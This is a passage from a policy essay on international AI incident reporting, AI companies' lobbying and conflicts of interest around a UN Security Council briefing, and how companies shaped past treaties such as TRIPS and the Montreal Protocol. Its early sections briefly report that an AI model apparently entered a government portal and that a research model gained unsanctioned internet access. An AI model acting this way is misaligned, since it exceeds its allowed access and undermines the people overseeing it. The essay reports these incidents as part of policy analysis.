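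No staff could read the logs of billions of runs, so a developer would need automated monitoring, which would miss some incidents and flag many harmless events. Small developers might need longer than 30 days. The 72-hour notice will sometimes be wrong, since it is only a first account. Signatories of the EU code handle this by recording which facts they do not yet have and updating the report later. In August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia that one of its models seemed to have entered the portal, that the weakness might still be open, and that details would follow.

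### Where the clause could go

A developer that operates worldwide would worry about sending the same report to a dozen governments in a dozen formats. SB 53 partly solves this problem by allowing California to designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that follows the designated rule also complies with California's. An eighth paragraph could let countries accept one another's reports in the same way. The EU already has a template for incidents involving general-purpose models, and the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on high-risk AI systems that it would align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible. A shared form therefore looks achievable, at least among OECD members.

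Australia is probably the best place to try the clause first. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The third recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", in the wording quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although some headlines announced that Australia would make reporting mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that there is no reporting rule or start date yet. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, so it will soon have to choose a definition, a threshold and a reporting deadline in hours.

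In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI proposed to work with the country on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI systems. Its response to a draft clause would show how much it is willing to accept. It might well resist the log checks, or ask for a promise that prosecutors will not use a prompt notice against the company that sent it. Australia is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents, and a company that fears prosecution will want its lawyers to read every notice first, which would delay reporting.

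Australia could adopt most of the clause without American help by placing the duty on any developer that does business there. But it could not make American regulators inspect OpenAI's logs or share what they found. That part of paragraph 7 would require an agreement with the United States, or a condition that developers show the logs directly to Australian officials.

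## Dealing with conflicts of interest

If OpenAI proposed a strict duty to report incidents, governments would have some reason to trust the proposal, because OpenAI would be among the first companies burdened by it. Most corporate requests are harder to judge. A company may ask for regulation of its own industry because it is worried, because it sees an advantage, or for both reasons. Delegates can't know its motives, but they can ask who would bear the burden of a request and compare what the company says at the UN with what it does elsewhere.

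### The case against listening

The strongest objection applies even if everyone involved is honest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Dario Amodei's fears about AI are genuine, but objects that he wants governments to require the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. This can happen without anyone planning it, because officials who know little about AI will tend to start from the practices of whichever company explains its own best.

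Rules can also raise rivals' costs. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story (Earle, 2026), quotes the former American diplomat James Andrew Lewis on the AI companies: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." If a testing regime cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, and a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does from the heaviest duties in SB 53, but an exemption based on revenue doesn't help a large company if the rule forbids the way it operates. A duty to monitor users, for example, would suit Anthropic but not a developer of downloadable models.

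A speech at the UN is also cheap publicity. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing the risks he described. Eight weeks later, the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Few companies can promote themselves to foreign ministers so soon before a share sale, though nobody can show that the speech increased the amount raised.

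Finally, a company can use global talks to delay national law. It supports an international agreement that will take years, then tells legislators at home to wait because separate national laws would conflict. If the talks fail, the company has avoided both the agreement and the national law. The best check is whether the company supports binding law at home while it speaks at the UN.

### What the Associated Press heard

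Four days after the September 2026 briefing, the Associated Press examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had to gain. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told its reporter, Garance Burke, that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Her story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggested that the midterm elections and the expected share sales might explain the companies' timing.

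Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the industry found talk of unproven threats more comfortable than talk of data centres' environmental effects, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. Her point about hacking doesn't fit the Council meeting, where speakers spent much of their time on the break-in at Hugging Face. Her point about war fits better, because none of the executives' reported requests concerned AI that armed forces use to find or attack targets. Military AI falls within the Council's remit, and Borenstein and Peltz noted that António Guterres had warned of "killer robots" the day before.

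Anthropic replied to Burke that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is true, but a company seeking an advantage over its rivals might have done the same. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, cited a recent pause in training the company's most advanced models, which is easier to check.

### Promises to slow down

The pause makes OpenAI look more consistent than it did on the day of the briefing, when reporters noted that both companies had just released new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause was under way when Altman told the Council that his company had slowed down unilaterally. OpenAI paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. But pausing for eleven days after something goes wrong is different from slowing down in advance, and OpenAI decided for itself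 when to start again.

Anthropic has a partial answer on the September releases too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay dated 12 September, called for safety work across the whole industry in three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

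Amodei wrote that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they were, not halting training or technical progress. A new release a few days later therefore broke no promise, provided that the evaluators had confirmed the model was safe. Without their judgement, almost any release could qualify, because "enough time" is so vague. A delegate could ask Anthropic which outside evaluators examined its September model and what they concluded.

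Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, partly because such agreements can protect the leading companies from competition. A government that allowed an exception for safety would have to make sure companies used it only for that purpose.

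Anthropic's record on written promises is weaker. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cite in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Seven months later, ABC News quoted Amodei assuring the Council, "We will slow down as much as necessary". He gave no threshold for slowing down, so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had broken this promise.

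In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would deprive people of AI's benefits, and might let authoritarian states build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The two companies also handled their share sales differently. Anthropic went ahead with its sale. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). A delay can have several causes, but it is at least a visible sacrifice.

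### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* and announced the coalition behind it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than a thousand people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

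Some signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose chief executive had argued before the Council for more open-source AI. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company. But rivalry can't explain why most of the others signed, and the February decision supports the charge about weakened pledges. The charge of self-serving lobbying needs more evidence, because the statement doesn't identify a law or a clause.

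Amodei's defence, in his 30 November essay, is that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by competing in it. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

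Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the trade a bad one. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that the company could influence rivals from second place. He also credits it with sometimes doing the right thing against its own interests, which the statement leaves out. This part of the dispute is likely to continue because outsiders can't easily measure how much of the industry's safety work Anthropic inspired.

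### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The investigative newsroom of POGO, a Washington watchdog, found another jump in AI companies' lobbying spending in the third quarter (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

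Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million before the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

The $180 million covers separate funds with different aims. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC whose ads have supported government oversight of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state AI laws. The two camps opposed each other in a New York congressional primary, where Anthropic-affiliated groups backed Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's frontier AI law. Earle reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, attacked Bores, who lost.

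This spending is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement to the Council about leaving the most important decisions to accountable governments. State laws are among the few binding rules that American developers face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist calls the company's state-by-state approach "reverse federalism", so OpenAI and Brockman, its president, appear to be pursuing different routes. OpenAI could reply that Brockman spends his own money, and that one strong federal law would be better than fifty state laws. The second argument depends on what the federal law would require. OpenAI had also lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was calling for global rules.

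Anthropic does better on this question. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to delay national law would be unlikely to ask for all three.

A week after the UN briefing, both companies also signed a White House agreement focused on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as self-regulatory. Critics can call this a substitute for law. OpenAI's representatives had argued that companies need independent auditors if the government won't regulate. That is reasonable as long as the companies don't help prevent regulation.

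Before the briefing, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing self-regulation through an industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. When Altman asked the Council for common standards, it would have helped delegates to know that his company was discussing who might set them.

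### Why hear companies anyway

Governments still need the incident logs and test results that only developers hold. If companies were kept out of the Security Council, they would lose a public way to influence politics but keep their lobbyists, super PACs and invitations to lunches with heads of government.

Some of the companies' requests would bind the companies themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list several from Amodei's November essay, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that governments should be able to block training or releases. Both rules would restrict Anthropic, and most people give more weight to a proposal that would hurt the person making it. But a mandatory wait can also benefit the leading developer, because it makes it harder for competitors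 to catch up. Governments would need to check how the wait affected smaller developers before taking the proposal as proof of good faith.

Critics can also use a company's public statements against it, a risk the company avoids if it says nothing in public. The November signatories built their case on Anthropic's warnings. Earlier that month, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

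### Keeping the industry out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention is probably the best-known treaty rule against industry influence. It requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The convention took effect in 2005 and has more than 180 parties, though the United States never ratified it.

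In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines for applying the article, based on the premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. Governments should reject voluntary agreements with the industry and any legislation it has helped to draft, and keep its employees out of their delegations to the treaty's meetings.

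Similar rules for AI would prohibit the Seoul commitments, the White House agreement and any submitted framework. They would probably also remove company employees from the Scientific Panel. But they might still allow Security Council briefings, because these are public and the briefer has no part in drafting.

Excluding tobacco companies was easier to justify than excluding AI companies would be. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, and doctors could establish this by studying patients, without the industry's help. Internal documents released in American lawsuits in the 1990s showed how long the companies had concealed what they knew. By contrast, most governments want more AI, and AI companies hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models.

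The tobacco guidelines recommend that governments get information from the industry by requiring regular reports, including on its lobbying and political donations. California could require the same of AI developers. A small country where no frontier developer is based has much less power to demand such reports, so it would lose the most from a rule that kept companies away from the UN.

Excluding companies also would not stop governments that share their interests from making their arguments for them. China's government owns the country's main tobacco company, and officials from the state tobacco monopoly have sat on China's delegations to the convention's meetings. On AI, ABC News noted that President Trump had struck deals with technology companies that tie the American economy more closely to their success.

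### Disclosure, balance and evidence

Disclosure is the easiest alternative. Members of the Scientific Panel already have to declare conflicts of interest, and the Council could ask the same of its briefers. But disclosure can make advice more biased, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A delegate who hears that a speaker has a financial interest still needs a way to check the speaker's claims.

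Other speakers can provide some of that check. The September 2026 meeting had three executives and one independent scientist, and none of the four came from a poorer country. Adding a safety researcher from Kenya or India would have taken a few minutes and might have meant leaving out a famous speaker. Preparing that person properly would take more work, since an outsider needs the companies' evidence in advance, and perhaps a travel grant and a visa. Independence is also a matter of degree in this field. Karpf called AI safety "a very small world", in which evaluators and developers often know one another and may later work together.

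Evidence that outsiders can check gives the best protection but is the most expensive. Karpf doubted that Amodei's embedded evaluators would stay independent, because they would depend on Anthropic if it paid them well and apply for jobs there if it paid them badly. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who thinks that METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

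*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics on the other side have attacked some outside evaluators in METR's field for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to AI risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation, so even an honest evaluator may not be able to give a clear answer.

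Government evaluators would not automatically solve the problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that, as of November, officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors will have the same conflict of interest as any evaluator paid by a company.

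Amodei's comparison with banking suggests a better arrangement. The American agency that supervises national banks is funded mainly by fees from those banks, but it hires the examiners and a bank can't dismiss them. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could choose the evaluators and decide what they may publish. Developers would have to pay fees, give up some secrecy and possibly delay each release by weeks. The arrangement would also need a law. News From The States (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, suggests that this is no longer a fringe idea, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

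### What a briefer should disclose

Without any new rule, a briefer could put the following on two pages and send them to all fifteen Council members before the meeting.

1. **Money at stake.** Any planned share sale or funding round, and any government contract that the proposal could affect. In September 2026, Amodei would have declared Anthropic's coming share sale.
2. **Lobbying and donations.** What the company, its senior executives and the groups they fund have spent on AI policy in the past year, and which bills they supported or opposed. Altman would have had to include Brockman's super PAC.
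3. **Who would pay.** What the request would cost the speaker's company, which parts the company already does, and which competitors would find it hardest to comply.
4. **Earlier promises.** Every public commitment on the same subject, with the date and reason for any change. Anthropic's list would include the pause commitments it dropped in February.
5. **Recent models.** What the company has released in the past three months, who tested it from outside, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish what they found.
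6. **Evidence.** Where delegates can find the data behind each factual claim, and which relevant incidents or test results the company is still withholding.

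## Staying through the negotiation: lessons from other industries

Most of a company's work remains after it has declared its interests and handed over a draft, because governments may then negotiate for years. There is little evidence yet about what AI companies can achieve in that time. Companies in other industries took part, with very different results, in the negotiations on intellectual property (the TRIPS agreement of 1994), the ozone layer (the Montreal Protocol of 1987), chemical weapons (the convention of 1993) and cybercrime (the UN convention of 2024).

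Companies tend to claim credit for treaties they like, and critics tend to blame companies for treaties they dislike. Four tests of influence help check both kinds of claim.

1. Timing: did the company act before the rule took shape? In the 1970s the jeans maker Levi Strauss started a campaign for a trade code against counterfeits, which failed partly because it came so late in the negotiations, according to Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*.
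2. Text: does the rule repeat the company's wording? The phrase "specially designed" in Resolution 1540 would fail this test, since it came from existing arms-trade controls.
3. Testimony: do the people who negotiated the rule credit the company? A diplomat who says that a lobby's draft shaped his own government's proposal is a better witness than the lobbyist.
4. Alternatives: can other causes be ruled out? If scientists find a hole in the ozone layer shortly before a manufacturer drops its opposition to regulation, the discovery may explain both the company's change of mind and the treaty.

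The timing test is the easiest to pass and provides the least evidence. None of the four cases fully passes the alternatives test, which is the hardest.

### TRIPS: a draft that moved governments

TRIPS requires members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets to a minimum standard. A country that breaks the rules and loses a dispute can face trade sanctions.

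In early 1986 Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, wanted the coming round of trade talks to cover intellectual property, but the European and Japanese governments were under no pressure from their own industries to agree. He asked the heads of Pfizer and IBM, Edmund Pratt and John Opel, whether they could create that pressure. They founded the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen American companies that included Merck, Monsanto, General Motors and Warner Communications.

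The committee did its most important work between the official meetings. *Analysis of the Political Processes for the Formation of the TRIPs Agreement* (Nishimura, 2007) describes how it limited the number of people each company could send and required them to have authority to make decisions. It then approached UNICE and Keidanren, the main business federations of Europe and Japan, but neither was very keen. European industry thought the existing treaties were mostly good enough, and steel and other traditional industries still dominated Keidanren. Both federations cared more about enforcing existing rights against piracy than about setting new standards.

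The three groups did not agree on a draft until June 1988. Japanese computer companies wanted a new kind of law for software, while the Americans and Europeans wanted to use copyright. The Americans accepted the term "proprietary information" in place of "trade secrets", an idea familiar in American and British law but less so elsewhere. The groups timed publication for a negotiating meeting in July.

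Governments then changed their positions. The European Community's 1987 proposal contained nothing concrete on how much protection countries should give. After UNICE lobbied the European Commission, the Community submitted detailed standards, though in return it wanted something for its wine producers, who were worried about the use of regional names. The committee had warned that if the United States demanded too much, it might get only an agreement on piracy, and the American government presented a revised draft with weaker standards. The American revision is the best evidence of influence in the case, because the companies persuaded their own government to ask for less. That is hard to explain as a government using business to repeat what it already wanted.

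The committee kept working for years after that. American business groups lobbied other countries' delegations in Geneva. The business federations also tried to win over developing countries and had some success in South Korea and Hong Kong. In Washington, Pfizer's general counsel testified on the committee's behalf before the Senate Finance Committee.

Drug companies had a great deal at stake. India had virtually abolished patents on medicines in 1970 and built an industry that copied drugs patented elsewhere. Patents in India and similar countries would raise prices there and increase income for the companies that had developed the drugs.

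Participants disagree about how much of the 1988 draft survived. Watal, who negotiated for India, calls it "very close to what became the final text" in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* (2025). Cottier, a Swiss negotiator, writes in *Working together towards TRIPS* that many of its formulations influenced governments' formal submissions or "even found their way into" them. But in his introductory review for *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015), a volume of negotiators' recollections, Antony Taubman concludes that the outcome "differed significantly" from what the main companies had sought.

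These judgements are easier to reconcile than they look, because a few changed clauses can matter a great deal in an otherwise similar text. Gorlin, the committee's consulting economist, summarised the near-final text of December 1991 in *Update on International Negotiations on Intellectual Property Rights* (1993). The text included twenty-year patents in all fields of technology, copyright for software, and the first international protection for trade secrets. But it excluded inventions of plants and animals, and it gave no "pipeline" protection for medicines invented before the agreement took effect. Developing countries had five years to comply, and ten before they had to grant patents on medicines. Pratt, in *Intellectual Property Rights and International Trade*, still thought the standards "inadequate" after the deal was done.

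One of the changes came from India. The United States wanted to allow only a few narrow grounds for compulsory licences, which let someone other than the patent owner make a product. Watal's delegation proposed merging the article on these licences with the one on use by governments, so that the same conditions would apply to both. The European Community, Canada and Japan supported India, which left the United States isolated among the four leading trading powers. The merged article became Article 31 and left countries free to choose their own grounds.

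Similar wording is also weaker evidence of the companies' influence than it seems. *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) points out that the companies had based their draft on the laws of industrialised countries. The negotiators drew on the same laws and on two nineteenth-century treaties, so the texts would have had a good deal in common even if no diplomat had read the companies' draft. The change in the governments' proposals after the draft came out is stronger evidence.

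American pressure is the main rival explanation under the alternatives test. Developing countries resisted broad rules on intellectual property because they knew they were behind in science and technology, according to the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025). From 1989 the United States listed countries, including India, whose intellectual property protection it considered weak, and could threaten them with trade sanctions. It could also offer market access for farm products and textiles. The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* gives both explanations, saying that business principles became the "blueprint" and that American trade power crushed the opposition.

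Trade pressure explains why India accepted an agreement it disliked. It explains much less about the agreement's contents, which the companies have a better claim to have influenced. Even so, Yeutter had asked them to organise, and Sell quotes the political scientist Cornelia Woll's warning that apparent lobbying success may show only that business and government had the same objectives.

### The Montreal Protocol: when a producer stops resisting

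Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and many foams, and they damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze consumption at 1986 levels and then halve it by the late 1990s, with similar limits on production. Governments later strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out. The treaty has stopped 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

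DuPont, the largest CFC producer, led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1985 (Smith, 1998). In a 1986 position statement, the company explained that it had expected ozone loss to be gradual and research to give answers fairly soon, so it had thought regulators could wait. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, accepted the idea of an international limit, and DuPont did the same within days.

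The companies had asked for a limit on growth, but the treaty cut production by half, so the case largely fails the text test. The American government pushed for deep cuts, at first of up to 95%, while the European Community, whose producers were still resisting, preferred a cap. DuPont probably helped most by making the American position easier to maintain at home. Between meetings it restarted its research on substitutes and lobbied in Washington and abroad.

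Accounts of DuPont's lobbying disagree. Smith writes that from 1986 to 1988 the company pressed for a quick binding agreement and for larger cuts than governments had planned. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile history, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". But a company could object to a unilateral American rule that left its European rivals alone and still support a treaty that covered everyone. Smith's claim about larger cuts fits 1988 better than 1986, since DuPont announced only in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The environmental lawyer David Doniger said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all" in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

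Historians give three explanations for DuPont's change of position, and the dates help to separate them.

In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas of DuPont says the company's view evolved with the best available scientific evidence. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, but researchers did not establish that CFCs caused it until about the time governments signed the treaty. Glas's explanation fits DuPont's March 1988 announcement much better, since that came nine days after an international panel reported ozone losses over populated regions.

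The threat of regulation better explains what happened in 1986. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit by environmentalists had led to a deadline for the Environmental Protection Agency to decide on further controls. If American companies were going to face limits anyway, they would want their foreign competitors to face them too.

The remaining explanation is profit. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new and better market. Substitutes cost more to make, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap. DuPont had suspended its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had no finished products to replace most CFCs, though some Europeans suspected at the time that the Americans had substitutes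 ready and were using the ozone scare to sell them. But DuPont had more chemists and money than its smaller rivals and could expect to do well in a race to develop substitutes.

Nobody can separate these causes completely, because the ozone hole made regulation more likely and regulation made substitutes worth developing. Maxwell and Briscoe combine DuPont's economic interest with the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American rules. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues that companies' decisions about technology also shaped the rules, whereas most accounts describe the rules forcing companies to innovate. Companies continued to shape the rules after 1987, as engineers from industry joined the treaty's technical panels and advised governments on which uses of CFCs could end and how soon. These engineers had more say over the details than DuPont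 had during the original negotiation.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: practising the inspections

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, noted that arms control treaties had seldom affected private companies directly. The convention had to affect them, because some common industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Inspectors would need to visit ordinary factories, where they might learn a company's formulas, production methods or customers.

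The industry's main economic interest was to keep those secrets. It also needed to repair its reputation, since Iraq had made the weapons it used in the 1980s from imported chemicals. And it wanted its home countries to join the convention, because the convention would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out.

Companies' most useful work between meetings was to open their plants for trial inspections. A government would choose a factory and send in a team to follow the draft procedures. The team recorded whether it could confirm what the plant was making, how long this took and what confidential information it saw. The government then reported the results to the other negotiators in Geneva. Such a report could give diplomats more convincing evidence that a particular rule was unworkable than any company speech.

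Australia did much to bring this work into the negotiation. In 1989 it hosted a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra. The 1992 report of the Conference on Disarmament, the body that negotiated the convention, lists Australian papers on a trial inspection and on a survey of the country's chemical industry, both dated 20 February 1992. A month later Australia presented a complete draft treaty, which helped governments settle the remaining disputes.

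The final text includes protections for companies. An annex on confidentiality sets rules for handling what inspectors learn, and it is as binding on states as the convention's main articles, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. During a challenge inspection, which one country can demand in another, the hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as they make a reasonable effort to show they are complying.

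These rules match what the industry wanted, but companies were not alone in wanting them. Defence ministries were also worried about foreign inspectors, and Britain practised inspections at its own military sites, so it is hard to tell which clauses exist because of chemical companies. Trapp (2012), a former official of the organisation that runs the inspections, also gives civil society a very important part in shaping the rules against chemical weapons, in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

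The ban itself had larger causes. The Cold War was ending, governments were newly worried about Iraq's chemical weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and in May 1991 the United States gave up its plan to keep a small stockpile. The companies can claim some credit for making inspections workable for factories, but much less for the decision to outlaw the weapons.

Chemical manufacturers kept working on the Chemical Weapons Convention after governments had agreed on the text. In April 1997 the US Senate was still deciding whether to approve it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a hearing at which the opening speaker called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and warned of industrial espionage. The president of the United States Business and Industrial Council was among the witnesses. The main association of American chemical manufacturers lobbied for approval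 and warned that its members would otherwise lose exports. The Senate approved the convention later that month. The argument about the burden on business would have been much harder to answer if a large industry had not said it could accept the inspections.

### The cybercrime convention: present throughout and still defeated

The UN cybercrime convention began with a Russian proposal that the General Assembly approved in 2019, despite opposition from the United States and many European countries. Technology companies took part from early on. In August 2023 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2023), a coalition of more than 155 companies, thanked the negotiating committee for its "robust and inclusive process". The coalition and Microsoft sent detailed comments to successive sessions, including suggested changes to individual articles.

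The companies wanted a narrow treaty. *Microsoft's pitch for the UN cybercrime treaty* (Axios, 2023) reported that Microsoft asked governments to criminalise only "core" offences such as illegal hacking, protect security researchers, and limit official access to private data. Researchers often break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, and a vague offence could make that a crime. Microsoft warned the committee that ambiguity in the draft could expose legitimate online activities to prosecution.

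These requests also suited the companies commercially. A broad treaty would bring more demands for customers' data, some from governments that customers distrust, and might put employees at legal risk if they refused. That doesn't make the requests wrong, and human rights groups, which had no such business to protect, asked for many of the same things.

No government put forward the full set of proposals. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom proposed stronger human rights safeguards, which the Cybersecurity Tech Accord supported. But these governments also wanted foreign help in catching criminals and were prepared to compromise to get it. In July 2024 the coalition was still listing what it called "fatal issues and omissions", and the committee adopted the text on 9 August.

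The final convention lets countries ask each other for electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the criminal didn't use a computer. An article on prevention encourages states to recognise the contribution of security researchers as far as national law permits, but it gives researchers no defence in court. The list of offences is much shorter than in Russia's original draft, but many Western governments had also fought for that, so it is impossible to say how much the companies contributed.

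Microsoft's *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, submitted to the August 2023 session, argued that success depended on a narrow scope and agreement by consensus. The committee adopted the text by consensus, but its scope was broad.

### Comparing the four cases

| Treaty | Who carried the companies' proposals | Timing | Text | Testimony | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS | United States, then the European Community and Japan | Passes: draft published before talks on the wording | Strong match, partly from shared sources | Indian and Swiss negotiators credit the draft | American trade pressure, deals on farm goods and textiles |
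| Montreal Protocol | United States, which went further than the companies | Passes: new position a year before adoption | Weak: companies sought a limit on growth, not a halving | Ambiguous: some Europeans suspected a commercial plan | Ozone hole, environmentalists' lawsuit, American regulation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia and other states that ran trials | Passes: trials took place during drafting | Partial: rules on secrecy match industry's needs | Credit shared with civil society | Defence secrecy, end of the Cold War, Iraq |
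| Cybercrime convention | Canada, New Zealand and Britain, on safeguards only | Passes: comments throughout | Weak: a mention of researchers, few of the limits sought | None clearly crediting companies | Human rights groups and Western governments wanted similar changes |

All four groups of companies acted early and kept at it for years, but the cybercrime group still lost, so persistence looks necessary but not sufficient. The cybercrime companies had no government willing to risk the whole agreement for their main demands. The other three groups had such a government, and it already favored roughly what they wanted. American AI developers can't currently meet that condition if they want a new global regulator.

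The more successful companies also had something governments needed. The Intellectual Property Committee had a text that three rival industries could accept. DuPont could develop substitutes, and chemical manufacturers had factories where inspectors could practise. Technology companies had plenty of expertise too, but many governments wanted the companies' customer data instead, and governments were writing a treaty to get it.

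It helped if the companies disliked the alternative more than the treaty, because this gave them a reason to compromise. Without a treaty, drug companies faced continued copying of their products, DuPont faced rules that might apply only in America, and chemical exporters faced trade restrictions if their countries stayed out. Most technology companies could have managed without a new cybercrime treaty, and diplomats presumably knew it.

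Agreement among competitors seems less important. It was vital for TRIPS, where the American government needed European and Japanese support. But DuPont changed its position while European producers were still resisting limits on CFCs. That split probably helped the Montreal Protocol more than a common position would have, since the industry could easily have united around a weaker limit.

### How far four cases can take the argument

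These are famous treaties, and people remember the first three partly because companies ended up supporting them. A fairer sample would include the tobacco convention, where governments tried to keep the industry out, and negotiations that companies managed to stop. Stopped negotiations are especially hard to study because there is no final text to compare with anyone's draft. Preventing rules is probably easier than writing them, and if so, these four cases leave out much of what corporate influence achieves.

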